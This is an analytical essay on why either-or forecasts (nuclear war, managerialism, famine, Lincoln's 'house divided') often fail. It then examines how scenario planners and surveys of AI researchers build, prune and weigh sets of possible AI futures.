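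In his 1981 farewell address, quoted in Humphry (1982), President Jimmy Carter warned that nuclear war might be only "a matter of time". Any event is a matter of time if its yearly risk never falls towards zero, whether that risk is 26% or 0.1%. A forecast without a deadline can't be proved wrong, and it gives little help to anyone deciding what to do in the next ten years.

Russell warned of the same bad outcome until the end of his life, but he described the alternative more broadly. In *The Last Essay*, written in 1967, he thought it practically certain that the next serious war would exterminate humanity, and he described the choice as between "nothingness and conciliation". Conciliation could include ordinary treaties between sovereign countries, so this version fits later events better than the 1950 one, but it also rules out less.

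### The managers who would rule the world

The American writer James Burnham made a more elaborate forecast in *The Managerial Revolution* (1941). He held that theories about the next form of society came down to three: capitalism would continue, socialism would replace it, or power would pass to managers, the people who actually run production. Under the third, managers would control the state, and the state would own the major industries. Burnham expected capitalism to disappear within a couple of decades at most, and the managerial order to be complete about fifty years after the First World War.

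He admitted that all three theories might be false, but argued that disproving the first two would by itself make the third "very probable", because there were no other serious contenders. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a reader starts with 30% each for capitalism and socialism, 20% for rule by managers and 20% for something else. Ruling out the first two raises rule by managers to 50%, but it also raises "something else" to 50%, because eliminating rivals supports every option that remains.

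Burnham also ruled out capitalism too soon. He listed nine signs of its decline, the most important being mass unemployment, which he predicted even total war would not end in the United States. American unemployment fell from almost 15% in 1940 to just over 1% in 1944. Capitalism changed a good deal after the war, but it was not replaced. Capitalist countries combined private ownership with welfare programmes and more government management of the economy.

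Burnham's forecast for world politics had the same structure. He thought a single world state was impossible because nobody could administer or police so many different peoples. He also believed that a large number of sovereign states could not continue, since that system was already collapsing. That left a few superstates, and he expected three, built around the industrial centres of Japan, Germany and the United States. He gave good reasons for rejecting a world state, which still does not exist. But he rejected the system of many states mainly because Germany was conquering several of them as he wrote. The United Nations had 51 members in 1945 and now has 193, many of them former colonies of the kind he doubted could become truly independent.

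In *Second Thoughts on James Burnham*, Orwell compared Burnham's forecasts with the news at the time he made them. Burnham expected Germany to win the war while it was winning. He described the Soviet Union as breaking apart when German troops were in the suburbs of Moscow, and as about to conquer all of Eurasia when its army was advancing through eastern Europe. Each time he predicted "a continuation of the thing that is happening". Orwell added that this habit leads people to expect change too quickly, even when they get its direction right.

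Orwell thought Burnham had this habit because he worshipped power. That is hard to check, and a simpler explanation is that the latest events are the easiest evidence to find and seem decisive while they are happening. The dates of the forecasts are more convincing than Orwell's explanation, though the forecasts all come from one author and were chosen by a hostile critic. Orwell accepted that the mistakes did not disprove Burnham's general theory.

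Orwell made a similar mistake in the same essay. He called capitalism "now obviously doomed" and said the real question was whether oligarchy or true democracy would replace it. He left out the possibility that capitalism would survive, which Burnham had at least listed before rejecting it.

Global Policy's *James Burnham’s managerialism eighty years later* describes how writers such as the economist John Kenneth Galbraith revived Burnham's idea in the 1960s, when many people expected capitalism and socialism to converge. Burnham had treated control by managers and the end of private ownership as one outcome. Managers do run most large companies, but those companies still have private shareholders.

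### Famine by 1975

Forecasts about population growth were better supported by arithmetic. A population can't grow forever on a finite planet, so eventually either births must fall or deaths must rise. In *The Population Bomb* (1968), the biologist Paul Ehrlich called these the "birth rate solution" and the "death rate solution". He also gave a date, predicting that hundreds of millions of people would starve in the 1970s whatever anyone did.

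A year earlier, the brothers William and Paul Paddock, an agronomist and a retired diplomat, had published *Famine 1975!*. They expected poor countries to need more food by 1975 than the United States could supply. The United States would therefore have to choose which countries to save, the way army doctors sort the wounded, and the brothers put India and Egypt among those beyond help.

India's wheat harvest rose from about 12 million tonnes in 1965 to about 20 million in 1970, as farmers adopted new varieties and used more fertilizer and irrigation. Famines killed many people in the 1970s, in Ethiopia and Bangladesh among other places, but far fewer than hundreds of millions. The average woman had about five children in the 1960s and has little more than two today. Over the same period the world's population grew from about 3.5 billion to more than 8 billion, and most of those people had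 more to eat than their grandparents.

The forecasters were right that population growth must eventually end through fewer births or more deaths, and so far it has slowed mostly through fewer births. Their mistake was to think this had to happen within ten years, because they assumed that food production was close to its limit. They had much less evidence for that assumption than for the claim that a limit exists. If the American government had followed the Paddocks' advice, it would have cut off food aid to India just as Indian harvests were improving.

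### An either-or forecast that came true

On 16 June 1858, Abraham Lincoln in effect accepted the Republican nomination for a US Senate seat with his speech *A House Divided*. He said that the government could not endure "permanently half slave and half free". He expected the country to become "all one thing or all the other", but didn't say when. Either the opponents of slavery would stop its spread and put it on a path to extinction, or its supporters would make it legal in every state.

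The longer trend supported Lincoln's rival, Senator Stephen Douglas. The country had been part slave and part free since its founding about seventy years earlier, and Douglas asked why it could not stay that way. He wanted the settlers in each new territory to decide whether to allow slavery. This approach was winning public support, but Lincoln rejected it as a "don't care" policy on a moral question.

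The first southern state seceded in December 1860, and war began the following April. In December 1865 the Thirteenth Amendment abolished slavery throughout the country. Lincoln's forecast was correct, and simply extending the trend would have given the wrong answer.

Lincoln could point to a mechanism behind his forecast. The free and slave states shared one government, so whichever side controlled it could impose its rules on the other. Every new western territory forced Congress to decide again whether to allow slavery there, and each new state changed the balance in the Senate. The Fugitive Slave Act of 1850 made people in free states help return those who had escaped slavery. In 1857 the Supreme Court ruled that Congress could not ban slavery in the territories, and Lincoln feared that another ruling would stop states from banning it too.

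Separate countries faced much less of this pressure. Brazil kept slavery until 1888, more than twenty years after the United States abolished it. The world could therefore stay part slave and part free for much longer than a single country could.

Lincoln's list also left out a third outcome. He said he did not expect the Union to dissolve, but eleven states left it and formed a slaveholding country that lasted four years. Ending it took a war that killed more than 600,000 soldiers. If the South had won, people might now remember the speech as a failed either-or forecast.

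| State that supposedly could not last | Expected cause of its end | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Rival countries with atomic bombs | War between them | It has lasted since 1949 |
| Capitalism | Mass unemployment and debt | It survived, with a larger role for governments |
| A fast-growing population | Famine in the 1970s | Food production kept up, and births fell later |
| A country half slave and half free | A struggle over the spread of slavery | War began within three years |

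In the American case, a shared government kept forcing a decision that neither side could accept losing. Nothing similar forced the nuclear powers to choose between world government and war, so they could keep putting off the choice while the standoff continued. Farmers, parents and governments also had time to adjust to population growth and unemployment. Before accepting that a middle state can't last, a reader might therefore ask what forces a decision, how often, and whether people can adapt in between.

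### Drawing conclusions from a biased record

How an either-or forecast turned out affects whether people remember it, so the failure rate among famous ones is a poor guide to whether those about AI will fail. Suppose that 30 out of 100 such forecasts came true, and that people remember 20% of the failures, because they are embarrassing, but only 5% of the successes, which soon seem obvious. People would then remember 14 failures and one or two successes, a failure rate of about 90% when the true rate is 70%. Lincoln's forecast is a success that people still remember, partly because he became president.

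Forecasts of human extinction have a further problem, because nobody would be left to record a correct one. This matters less for the nuclear forecasts than it may seem, since even Russell expected survivors in 1945. An accidental explosion, or an attack on one city, would have left billions of people alive to notice it, so the absence of such events since 1945 is evidence about how often they happen.

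It is harder to tell whether survival is also evidence about the risk of extinction. If 1,000 worlds each had a 1% yearly risk of extinction and another 1,000 each had a 5% risk, about 450 of the first group and about 17 of the second would remain after 80 years. People in a surviving world could infer that they were probably in the safer group, even though everyone able to ask the question has survived. Philosophers disagree about whether this is the right way to count. If it isn't, a long history without extinction may be little evidence about the risk.

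Warning of a disaster can also help prevent it. In late 1945, Manhattan Project scientists at Oak Ridge began writing to 154 leaders in science, culture and politics about establishing a world government. They received more than 100 replies, according to Inkstick's *Manhattan Project Scientists Believed the Way We Get Out Alive*. Campaigns like this may have made leaders more afraid of nuclear war and more willing to sign treaties. If so, it would be unfair to mock the scientists for warning of a war that didn't happen.

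The forecasters claimed that only world government could prevent disaster, but so far countries have avoided nuclear war without one. Their warning may have been useful, but that would not make their either-or claim correct.

The order of events can help show how much credit a warning deserves. New wheat varieties reached India in the mid-1960s, before Ehrlich published his book, so the book can't explain the better harvests of the next few years. Earlier fears of famine might explain them, because they encouraged foundations and governments to pay for the research. A warning can also make its own prediction more likely. Douglas used Lincoln's speech to accuse him of wanting a war between North and South, and such claims made southerners more afraid of a Republican president.

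Some of the forecasts could still come true. Russell's deadline of 2000 has passed, but his statement that either war or civilization must end had no deadline, and neither did Einstein's belief that sovereign nations make war inevitable. Oelrich thought the world of 2007, with more nuclear powers and less certain alliances, looked more like the one the scientists had imagined than the Cold War did.

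The nuclear case also shows only one way history could have gone. In *Scenarios of AI and Scenarios of the Society*, Virmajoki and Laakkonen (2024) ask what would have happened if the bomb had been ready in the early 1930s. Hitler's Germany and imperial Japan might have sought it during an economic depression, which could have led to early nuclear wars or an earlier form of deterrence. They conclude that the effects of AI will similarly depend on the state of the world when it arrives. They also compare the two technologies' speed of development, civilian and military uses, and influence on the balance of power.

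Nobody can check this thought experiment, and it relies on broad similarities, but it weakens any simple lesson from the bomb. If decades of nuclear peace depended on one country getting the weapon first, at the end of a war that had exhausted its rivals, that peace is poor evidence that people will manage the next dangerous technology equally well. For the same reason, a disaster in the 1930s would not have shown that every such technology leads to ruin.

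A fair test of either-or forecasts would need a sample that researchers chose without knowing the results. They might take every book on public affairs from certain years and select those that allow only two or three futures, including the dull and forgotten ones. They would record each forecast's alternatives and deadline before anyone looked up what happened. They would also have to group forecasts that rely on the same mechanism. Russell, Einstein and Snow all feared the same weapons in the same world, so their forecasts are closer to one case than to three.

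No such sample seems to exist. Tetlock's long study of political experts came closer than most, since he chose the questions in advance and scored all the answers. But he also gave the experts a complete list of outcomes, so his results can't show how often people leave out the one that happens. The four cases in the table come from well-known books and speeches, and only one of the forecasts came true. Even if they were a random sample, the usual 95% confidence interval for the true success rate would run from about 1% to 81%.

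## How scenario planners build and choose sets of futures

In the 1950s, while Russell and Einstein were warning that nuclear weapons left humanity only two choices, Herman Kahn was at the RAND Corporation describing as many different nuclear wars as he could. His book *On Thermonuclear War* (1960) contains a table of "tragic but distinguishable postwar states", which range from 2 million American deaths and a one-year economic recovery to 160 million deaths and a recovery that takes a century. Many readers found this monstrous, but the table addressed a real weakness in the either-or forecasts. Someone who classes every row as "the end of civilization" has no reason to prefer a policy that leads to the first row over one that leads to the last.

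In *The Year 2000* (1967), Kahn and Anthony Wiener started from a "surprise-free" projection of existing trends and then varied it. They knew that thirty-three years were very unlikely to pass without a surprise.

The oil company Shell turned scenarios into a tool for managers. Pierre Wack, who led the work, described it in the *Harvard Business Review* in 1985. His team's first scenarios assigned different values to obvious uncertainties such as the oil price, and managers learned little from them because they already knew the price was uncertain. The team then tried to separate what was bound to happen from what was still open. Wack compared this to seeing heavy monsoon rain at the head of the Ganges and predicting that floods will follow downstream several days later.

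Most of Shell's managers expected the oil supply to keep growing smoothly. Wack's team listed what would have to happen for them to be right. Companies would have to find enormous new reserves. Producing countries would have to pump as much as their customers wanted, even when they had no use for the extra money. And no war or accident could be allowed to interrupt supply, because there would be no spare capacity to replace the lost oil. The team called this the "three miracles" scenario. Shell's managers had already worked through a disruption of this kind when Arab producers imposed an embargo in October 1973 and the price of oil roughly quadrupled within months.

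Shell's scenario team gave managers a reason to doubt the future they expected by showing that it depended on three "miracles". Anyone who disagreed could say which of the three they thought was likely. The exercise is only weak evidence that scenario planning works in general, because Shell is one company, the account comes from the man who led the exercise, and companies whose scenarios missed the oil embargo had little reason to write about them.

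### Two uncertainties and four stories

Most scenario workshops today follow some version of this procedure:

1. Name the decision and the period it covers.
2. List the forces that could affect the result.
3. Rank them by how much they matter and how uncertain they are.
4. Take the two at the top, give each two opposite values, and cross them to make a grid with four corners.
5. Write a story for each corner and test the decision against all four.

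Four stories are few enough to discuss in a day, and nobody can mistake them for a single forecast. But the grid also leaves out many possible futures. Suppose a group plans for AI using two questions, whether progress is fast or slow and whether one developer leads or many do. Three yes-or-no questions also matter: whether alignment works, whether anyone can download the best models, and whether countries sign a treaty. The five questions allow 32 combinations, eight in each corner of the grid, and the group describes only one from each corner.

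Even if the group always picks the most likely combination of answers, its stories may cover less than half of the probability. If the likelier answer to each of the three extra questions has a 70% chance, each story covers 0.7³, or about 34%, of the probability in its corner of the grid. The four stories together therefore cover about 34% of the total. The other 66% belongs to futures that fit the grid but match none of the stories.

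Writers often tie the extra factors to the axes, for example by having alignment fail in both fast stories and succeed in both slow ones. Readers then can't tell whether speed or misalignment causes the harm. The set also leaves out the future in which progress is fast and alignment works, though nobody has argued against it.

### Checking every combination

The astronomer Fritz Zwicky used a more systematic method, morphological analysis, to look for new kinds of jet engine in the 1940s. Tom Ritchey later developed a computer-aided version for policy problems at the Swedish Defence Research Agency. Analysts list the factors, give each one several levels and form every combination. They then discard any combination containing two levels that can't occur together.

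Here is a small example with five factors, describing the world in 2040.

| Factor | First level | Second level | Third level |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI progress | Stalls at the 2026 level | Gradual | Superintelligence |
| Leading developers | One | A few | Many |
| Alignment | Mostly fails | Works in part | Reliable |
| International agreement | None | Safety standards | Enforced ban on superintelligence |
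| Share of work AI does | Little | Some | Most |

Five factors with three levels each give 243 combinations but only 90 pairs to check. The gap grows quickly as factors are added, and ten such factors give 59,049 combinations but only 405 pairs.

Suppose the analysts rule out three pairs. By definition, superintelligence can't exist alongside an enforced ban on it. AI that stalls at its 2026 level can't do most of the world's work, because robots still can't do most physical jobs. An enforced ban can't coexist with many leading developers, because inspectors can't monitor them all. Each pair appears in 27 combinations, but a few combinations contain more than one pair, so 174 remain.

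The first exclusion follows from logic, the second depends on facts about robots, and the third is a guess about inspectors that a critic could reasonably reject. Of the 174 combinations, 54 include superintelligence. Three further claims, all common in writing about AI, reduce those 54 to a few.

| Claim added | Superintelligence combinations left |
|---|---|
| None | 54 |
| One developer always ends up ahead of all others | 18 |
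| Alignment either works or fails, with nothing in between | 12 |
| Superintelligence soon does most of the work | 4 |

The last four scenarios differ only in whether alignment works and whether countries have agreed safety standards. A writer who thinks standards no longer matter by then is left with two endings, one in which a single developer controls a superintelligence and one in which nobody does. *AI 2040* gives a similar pair of outcomes for an uncontrolled race.

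All three claims may be true. Laying them out this way shows how many combinations each one rules out. The claim about a single leader removes two-thirds of the combinations it applies to, so it needs a good argument. Someone who expects a lasting balance of power can see that this is the claim to dispute.

The counts are not probabilities, since a single combination could be more likely than the other 173 together. Checking pairs also misses contradictions that appear only when three factors combine. The table leaves out any future that depends on a sixth factor, and it has no row for "something else". People who see a long list of combinations may not notice these omissions, since even mechanics gave too little weight to branches missing from a fault tree.

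### Factors that push on each other

Two conditions can be compatible but unlikely to last together. Wolfgang Weimer-Jehle proposed cross-impact balance in 2006 to account for this. Analysts score how strongly each condition promotes or hinders every other one, and keep only the combinations in which the conditions support each other.

In the invented example below, a positive score represents influence towards the condition at the top of the column, and a negative score represents influence towards its opposite.

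| If this is the case | Tense US–China relations | Strict safety rules | Fast AI progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relations are tense | – | −2 | +3 |
| Relations are calm | – | +2 | −1 |
| Rules are strict | −1 | – | −2 |
| Rules are weak | +1 | – | +2 |
| Progress is fast | +2 | +1 | – |
| Progress is slow | −2 | −1 | – |

A world with tense relations, weak rules and fast progress is stable because each condition has the support of the other two. Weak rules and fast progress push relations towards tension (1 + 2 = 3), tension and fast progress push towards weak rules (−2 + 1 = −1), and tension and weak rules push towards fast progress (3 + 2 = 5). By the same test, a calm world with strict rules and slow progress is also stable, but the other six combinations are not.

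The analysts have narrowed eight possible worlds to two, a race and a truce. This result depends entirely on the scores, though it resembles a discovery of attractors. Suppose the analysts decide that fast progress frightens voters more than they had thought, and raise the score for its push towards strict rules from 1 to 3. A race with strict rules then replaces the race with weak rules as a stable world. Nobody has the data to measure that score. Analysts who use this method on AI should therefore vary their scores and report which combinations remain stable under most of the changes.

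### Starting from the plan

Robert Lempert and colleagues at RAND developed a method called scenario discovery, which starts from a plan instead of a future. Analysts simulate the plan thousands of times under different assumptions and mark the runs in which it fails. They then use a search program to find a simple description of the conditions that most failures share, and that description becomes the scenario.

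Suppose planners simulate a treaty limiting AI chips 1,000 times, and the treaty fails in 200 runs. They search the results and find that most failures occur when algorithmic efficiency more than triples each year and countries hide more than 3% of their chips. Both conditions hold in 180 runs, and the treaty fails in 150 of them. In a scenario defined by these two conditions, the treaty therefore fails in 83% of runs. The scenario includes 75% of all failures and misses the other 50.

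These two percentages measure how much the scenario leaves out, which a two-by-two grid doesn't. But a simulation can only produce failures that its designers allowed for. If the model assumes that both governments want the treaty to survive, neither will abandon it in any run. Tested models of AI are also scarce. In the RAND report *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) discuss two influential models that estimate when AI will match people and how fast it will improve afterwards. They found that nobody had systematically replicated or stress-tested either model.

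### Whether scenarios should have probabilities

In 2000 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change published 40 scenarios of future greenhouse gas emissions and declined to say which were more likely. The climate scientist Stephen Schneider objected that people who used the scenarios would make up their own probabilities, perhaps by treating all 40 as equally likely. Arnulf Grübler and Nebojsa Nakicenovic, who had worked on the scenarios, replied that changes in population, technology and politics can't be repeated like experiments, so there was no scientific basis for assigning probabilities.

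The best argument for leaving probabilities out is that a busy manager who sees one story labelled 50% will plan for it and ignore the rest, which turns the exercise back into a single forecast. Waiting for agreed numbers can also delay preparation. Sarma and colleagues point out that defence planners prepare for a war over Taiwan without first agreeing on its odds. They recommend treating AI forecasts the same way, by concentrating on scenarios that are plausible, consequential and demanding instead of debating exact probabilities.

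But planners can't prepare for everything, and calling a scenario "plausible" already means that its probability is above some minimum. Without probabilities, people tend to count scenarios instead. Suppose one policy fails in one scenario out of ten and another fails in four. If the first policy's one failure scenario has a 40% chance and the second policy's four have a combined chance of 10%, the first policy is four times as likely to fail, even though it fails in fewer scenarios. Later experience with emissions scenarios also supports Schneider. Many studies presented the highest pathway in a newer set as "business as usual", which Zeke Hausfather and Glen Peters criticized in 2020 as misleading.

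Decision-makers often don't need a full set of probabilities. If a safeguard costs $5 billion and would prevent a $100 billion loss under certain conditions, it is worth buying on average when those conditions have more than a 5% chance of occurring. People who put the chance at 20% and 60% can agree to buy it without settling their disagreement. This approach works well with scenario discovery, which identifies the conditions first. It helps less when one person says 1% and another says 50%, as happens with AI catastrophe, or when the safeguard is as costly as stopping AI development for ten years.

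When planners need probabilities, it makes more sense to assign them to broad outcomes than to detailed scenarios, because a single scenario can be very unlikely even if the outcome it leads to is not.

### Effects on the people who take part

Consultants often say that scenarios cure overconfidence. Paul Schoemaker tested this in 1993 with business students, who gave a range for each of several uncertain quantities and then worked with scenarios. Their ranges generally widened. Since most people give ranges that are too narrow, this was probably an improvement, though widening a range doesn't always make it more accurate.

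Suppose a forecaster's 90% ranges contain the true value only half the time. If the errors follow a bell curve, making every range 50% wider raises the share to about 69%, and reaching 90% would require ranges about 2.4 times as wide as the originals. For a forecaster whose ranges were already accurate, the same 50% widening would raise the share to almost 99%, making the ranges less informative than they should be. Researchers who measure only the change in width can't tell these two cases apart.

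Philip Meissner and Torsten Wulf (2013) compared scenario planning with conventional strategy tools in an experiment with management students. Scenario planning reduced framing bias, in which people choose differently depending on whether the same options are described as gains or losses. Students who went through the whole process also made better decisions, which is a more useful result than wider ranges. But a classroom case lasts a few hours and researchers can assess the answer, whereas the results of a decision about AI may take decades to appear.

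Experienced people don't always respond to scenarios as students do. Shardul Phadnis and colleagues (2015) ran field experiments with experts judging long-term transport investments. Using several scenarios did not consistently raise or lower the experts' confidence. They rated an investment higher or lower depending on how well it did in the scenario they had just used, and after several scenarios they preferred more flexible investments. So whoever chooses the scenarios can influence which investments look good.

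In *Polyscene*, Abdelwahed, Espasa and Meneguzzi (2026) write that the evidence on whether scenario planning reduces bias is mixed. The result of the forecasting tournament that trained some volunteers to use scenarios is consistent with this, since the training improved accuracy only modestly. Nobody has shown that scenario exercises improve decisions about AI.

### How one set of AI scenarios lost most of its combinations

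The Centre for Future Generations (CFG) has helpfully documented how it arrived at its five AI scenarios with two endings each, which makes its work unusually easy to criticize. Between August 2024 and April 2025, the team listed 25 factors that could change major decisions, then kept nine that seemed reasonably independent of one another. It turned each into a yes-or-no question, such as whether AI can make AI research at least three times faster, or whether at least 20 countries, including the United States and China, have agreed to binding limits.

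Nine such questions give 512 combinations. CFG lists four kinds that it removed.

| Combination removed | CFG's reason |
|---|---|
| AI can't automate AI research, and nobody has solved alignment for very capable systems | Alignment matters less when AI is weaker |
| One developer is far ahead, the US lead over China is narrow, and there is no treaty | These can't all be true |
| Powerful open models exist without large-scale misuse | Misuse matters more for policy |
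| The US and China race, but AI can't automate AI research | Governments would not give AI that priority |

Together these rules leave 210 combinations. The team then grouped these into about ten narratives, relying mostly on its own judgement about which futures were similar enough to belong in the same narrative.

Some of the reasons are weaker than others. CFG defines a narrow US lead as less than a year, which, read literally, includes a world where a Chinese developer is far ahead of everyone. The second rule excludes that world unless there is a treaty. The last rule assumes that governments won't start racing until AI speeds up research, but they might start earlier because they expect it to.

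CFG says its third rule leaves out harmless open models "not because it is unlikely" but to keep the set manageable and useful for policy. (Its own coding of the rule describes the opposite case, open models with weak safeguards, though 210 combinations remain either way.) The omission doesn't matter to planners preparing for misuse, but it can bias a test of a ban on open models, because the set includes only futures in which the ban could prevent serious harm and none in which it would take away a useful technology for no benefit.

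After outside criticism, the team restored some of the possibilities it had removed. CFG consulted 20 experts without direct ties to the AI industry. The first draft assumed that an arms race between governments would end in acute conflict because a tense balance can't last. Some experts found no convincing argument for this in the draft and thought the rivals might act more cautiously and stay divided for a long time, so the team added a second ending in which they do. The panel also included Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland, two of the people behind *AI 2027*, so the two projects may share some errors.

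### Gaps in scenario work on AI

Most research that uses scenarios has different aims. *Scenarios in Computing Research* (Barnett, Kieslich and colleagues, 2025) searched ten years of papers in the main digital library for computing and found 59 that used scenarios to explore the future of a new technology. AI was the main subject of 21, and 20 of those were from 2022 or later.

| Main purpose | Papers |
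|---|---|
| Learn what users and others need or value | 22 |
| Help marginalized groups imagine their own futures | 12 |
| Provoke thought about ethics | 10 |
| Anticipate threats | 10 |
| Explore reactions to a new technology | 5 |

None of these purposes requires a complete set of futures. A designer who shows older people a story about a voice assistant to learn their worries may need only one good story. The field also has six names for much the same method, so researchers can easily miss each other's work. Barnett and colleagues think scenarios could be used much more in regulation and policy.

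They also looked at who writes the stories, and found that participants had real control over the process in only five papers. This affects which futures get pruned, because people leave out what they haven't experienced. In one of the five, indigenous communities in Namibia and Angola walked together through their own surroundings and discussed what technology might help them there. A group of AI researchers would probably have come up with different futures.

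Sarma and colleagues reviewed work closer to the arguments about extinction and dictatorship. They found a young field with few independent models and no way yet to check forecasts of AGI against its arrival. They also report the standard objection to detailed scenarios, that a scenario can be implausible as a whole even if each step is plausible.

Sarma and colleagues also narrow the range of futures in their own review. They identify three disputes: whether current methods are enough to reach AGI, how quickly AGI would spread through the economy, and how fast it would improve after matching people. They describe two positions on each of the first two questions and three on the last, which gives 12 combinations, but they summarize expert opinion in only four. They acknowledge that experts often hold mixed views, but a planner who prepares only for those four will miss, for example, a world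 in which AGI arrives soon and spreads quickly but then barely improves for a decade.

They also mostly assume that investment and progress continue. They acknowledge that a long stagnation is possible and would greatly change the strategic picture, but they "do not develop that alternative scenario in detail". This limit is reasonable for a review of AGI forecasts, but it fits less well with their advice to prepare for a range of futures. They suggest that plans for demanding scenarios often help in easier ones, which is true of hiring technical experts but not of a costly treaty to slow technology that has already stalled.

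Their most practical suggestion is to decide in advance which events would make planners change their assumptions. Two of their examples are AI that completes software projects lasting several weeks on its own, and AI that substantially automates more than half of AI research. Neither had clearly happened by late 2026, but both were closer. METR's November 2026 report estimated that public models could handle tasks of up to 27 hours and found that this length doubles about every 3.6 months. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that its model Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. Planners who had written down these triggers would now be getting ready to drop the slower scenarios, which they could otherwise keep by reinterpreting the evidence.

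Large language models now write some of these texts. Two of the 59 computing papers used scenarios generated by language models, and models from three companies drafted most of the RAND review. A model can produce hundreds of variations in minutes, but different models may leave out the same futures if they were trained on similar texts. The RAND team said it watched for shared blind spots and found no consistent bias, though omissions are harder to notice than false statements.

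### Searching for different outcomes

Abdelwahed and colleagues' program, Polyscene, is designed to keep analysts from overlooking strange futures in favor of familiar ones. An analyst describes the starting situation, the actors and their goals, and the conditions under which each event can happen. The analyst also chooses the questions that distinguish one outcome from another and sets a maximum number of events. The program searches every sequence of events within that limit and returns one story for each different outcome it can reach.

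It rejects some stories, though it doesn't rank any by likelihood. Each action in a story must serve the actor's goals, respond to something, or prepare for a later action that does one of these. The events must be connected, at least one thing the organization cares about must change, and the outcome must differ from the one the organization expects.

Abdelwahed and colleagues tried it on possible wars among China, Iran, Israel, Russia, Ukraine and the United States, using the situation on 1 January 2021. Six countries form 15 pairs, so there are 2¹⁵, or 32,768, combinations of wars. With a limit of five events, the program found eight outcomes, and only five of the pairs were at war in any of them. By the start of 2026, three of those five pairs had fought (Russia and Ukraine, Iran and Israel, and Iran and the United States), and none of the other ten had.

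The starting data already classed seven pairs as hostile or tense, and all three wars were among those seven, so the program's achievement was to narrow seven pairs to five. This is less impressive than it looks against chance, since someone who picked five pairs at random would include all three wars only about 2% of the time. The researchers also built the model after the wars had happened, and they present the comparison with the actual wars as an illustration, not a separate test.

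The limit on events prunes the set as well.

| Maximum number of events | Outcomes found |
|---|---|
| 4 | 5 |
| 5 | 8 |
| 6 | 9 |
| 7 | 11 |

In June 2025, Russia was at war with Ukraine while Iran was at war with the United States. Both wars appear together in a story with seven events, but not in any with five. The program had similar trouble with shipping. It found the long diversion of ships from the Red Sea that began in December 2023, but not the halts at European car factories a month later, because reaching them took too many steps. It also missed the shipping company that moved cargo across Panama by rail during a drought, because the model didn't include a railway.

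That last problem would come up constantly in an AI version. For wars, the researchers could use an existing list of the types of event that occur between countries, but for shipping they had to assemble 17 types of action from several sources and decide what each one required and caused. No standard list exists for AI, so an analyst would have to decide in advance whether, for example, a company can voluntarily give up control of a superintelligence. If the analyst leaves that action out, the program can't find a future in which it happens, however many events it allows.

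Rejecting the expected outcome creates a different gap. In the test on wars, the expected outcome was that no pair would be at war, so peace among all six countries could not appear in the results. Leaving out the expected outcome is useful for managers who already have a plan for it, but it would be a poor way to inform a public debate about AI, in which people expect different things. A ministry that expected slow, ordinary change and a company that expected superintelligence would each receive a set that left out the future it expected.

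## What surveys and scored forecasts show about AI outcomes

Few AI researchers are as sure of one future as that ministry or that company. In October 2023, Grace, Stewart and colleagues surveyed 2,778 people who had recently published at six leading AI conferences and journals (*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, 2024). They asked respondents to assume that machines will one day do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and to assign probabilities totalling 100% to five possible long-run effects on humanity. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) lists the options, which researchers have used since 2016: extremely good (such as rapid growth in human flourishing), on balance good, more or less neutral, on balance bad, and extremely bad (such as human extinction).

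Every future fits somewhere on this scale, so the list needs no catch-all option. But each option covers very different futures. Different respondents might rate a comfortable life under a permanent dictator as good, neutral or extremely bad.

Most of the researchers surveyed (64%) gave some probability to both extremely good and extremely bad outcomes, so the spread in the average forecast isn't just the result of averaging optimists with pessimists. The mean probability of an extremely bad outcome was 9% and the median was 5%. Only about one in ten respondents put it at 25% or more. Among people who thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones, 48% still gave at least 5% to an extremely bad outcome. Among those who thought bad outcomes more likely, 59% gave at least 5% to an extremely good one.

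Most surveyed researchers don't seem to concentrate their probability estimates on the extremes either. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reports that the median probabilities in the 2016 survey were 25% for a good outcome, 20% for an extremely good one, 10% for a bad one, and 5% for an extremely bad one.

Only 15% of the people Grace and colleagues contacted in 2023 replied. The team looked for signs that the low response rate had distorted the results and found none that would matter much. The answers also depend on how researchers word the question, which is a more serious problem.

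### Four questions about disaster

Grace and colleagues also asked each respondent one of three questions about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". The table compares the answers with those for the worst of the five outcomes.

| What respondents judged | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| An extremely bad outcome, as one of five options | 5% | 9% |
| AI causes extinction or severe disempowerment | 5% | 16% |
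| The same, because people can't control AI | 10% | 19% |
| AI causes extinction or severe disempowerment within 100 years | 5% | 14% |

Losing control of AI is only one way for AI to cause extinction, so the third row can't be more probable than the second. The respondents still gave it a higher probability, just as the forecasters in Istanbul did when Tversky and Kahneman added an invasion of Poland to the scenario. Each person saw only one version, so nobody contradicted themselves directly.

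The difference between the first two rows is harder to justify. Nearly everyone would call extinction extremely bad, and the first question also told people to assume that very capable AI will exist, so its answers should be at least as high as those to the second. Instead, its mean is little more than half as large. The number of options may explain this, since an even split gives 20% to each of five options but 50% to each of two. The medians are the same, though, so the wording seems to matter most for people who give high answers.

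Grace and colleagues cite a much larger effect from a related study. College graduates' estimates of AI's existential risk were lower by a factor of nearly a million when the researchers first showed them the odds of some rare events.

Forecast dates also depend on how the question is asked. The 2023 respondents gave a 50% chance that machines could do every task better and more cheaply by 2047, but for every occupation they gave the same chance by 2116. The 69-year gap is hard to explain, because an occupation is more or less a collection of tasks. When people named the year for a 50% chance, it was 17 years away on average, while the probabilities others gave for particular years implied 34.

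These results make it unwise to quote "5%" or "9%" as the risk according to AI researchers. It is more reliable to say that 38% to 51% of respondents, depending on the question's wording, gave disaster at least a 10% chance, and that the median answer was always 5% or 10%.

### How large the effects might be

The Forecasting Research Institute surveys a standing panel of experts in AI, economics and policy, along with superforecasters and members of the public. In its April and May 2026 survey, *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, panelists estimated how important AI will be by 2040 on a scale created by the statistician Nate Silver.

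| Importance of AI by 2040 | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Technology of the decade, like credit cards, or less | 30% | 34.5% |
| Technology of the century, like electricity | 35% | 34% |
| Technology of the millennium, like agriculture | 24% | 23% |
| Technology of the epoch, like the rise of humans | 11% | 8.5% |

Narayanan and Kapoor compare AI with electricity in "AI as Normal Technology", so their view of how large AI's effects will be matches the level the experts consider most likely. But the experts also give a 35% chance of larger effects, which a scenario writer who follows only the most likely branch would leave out.

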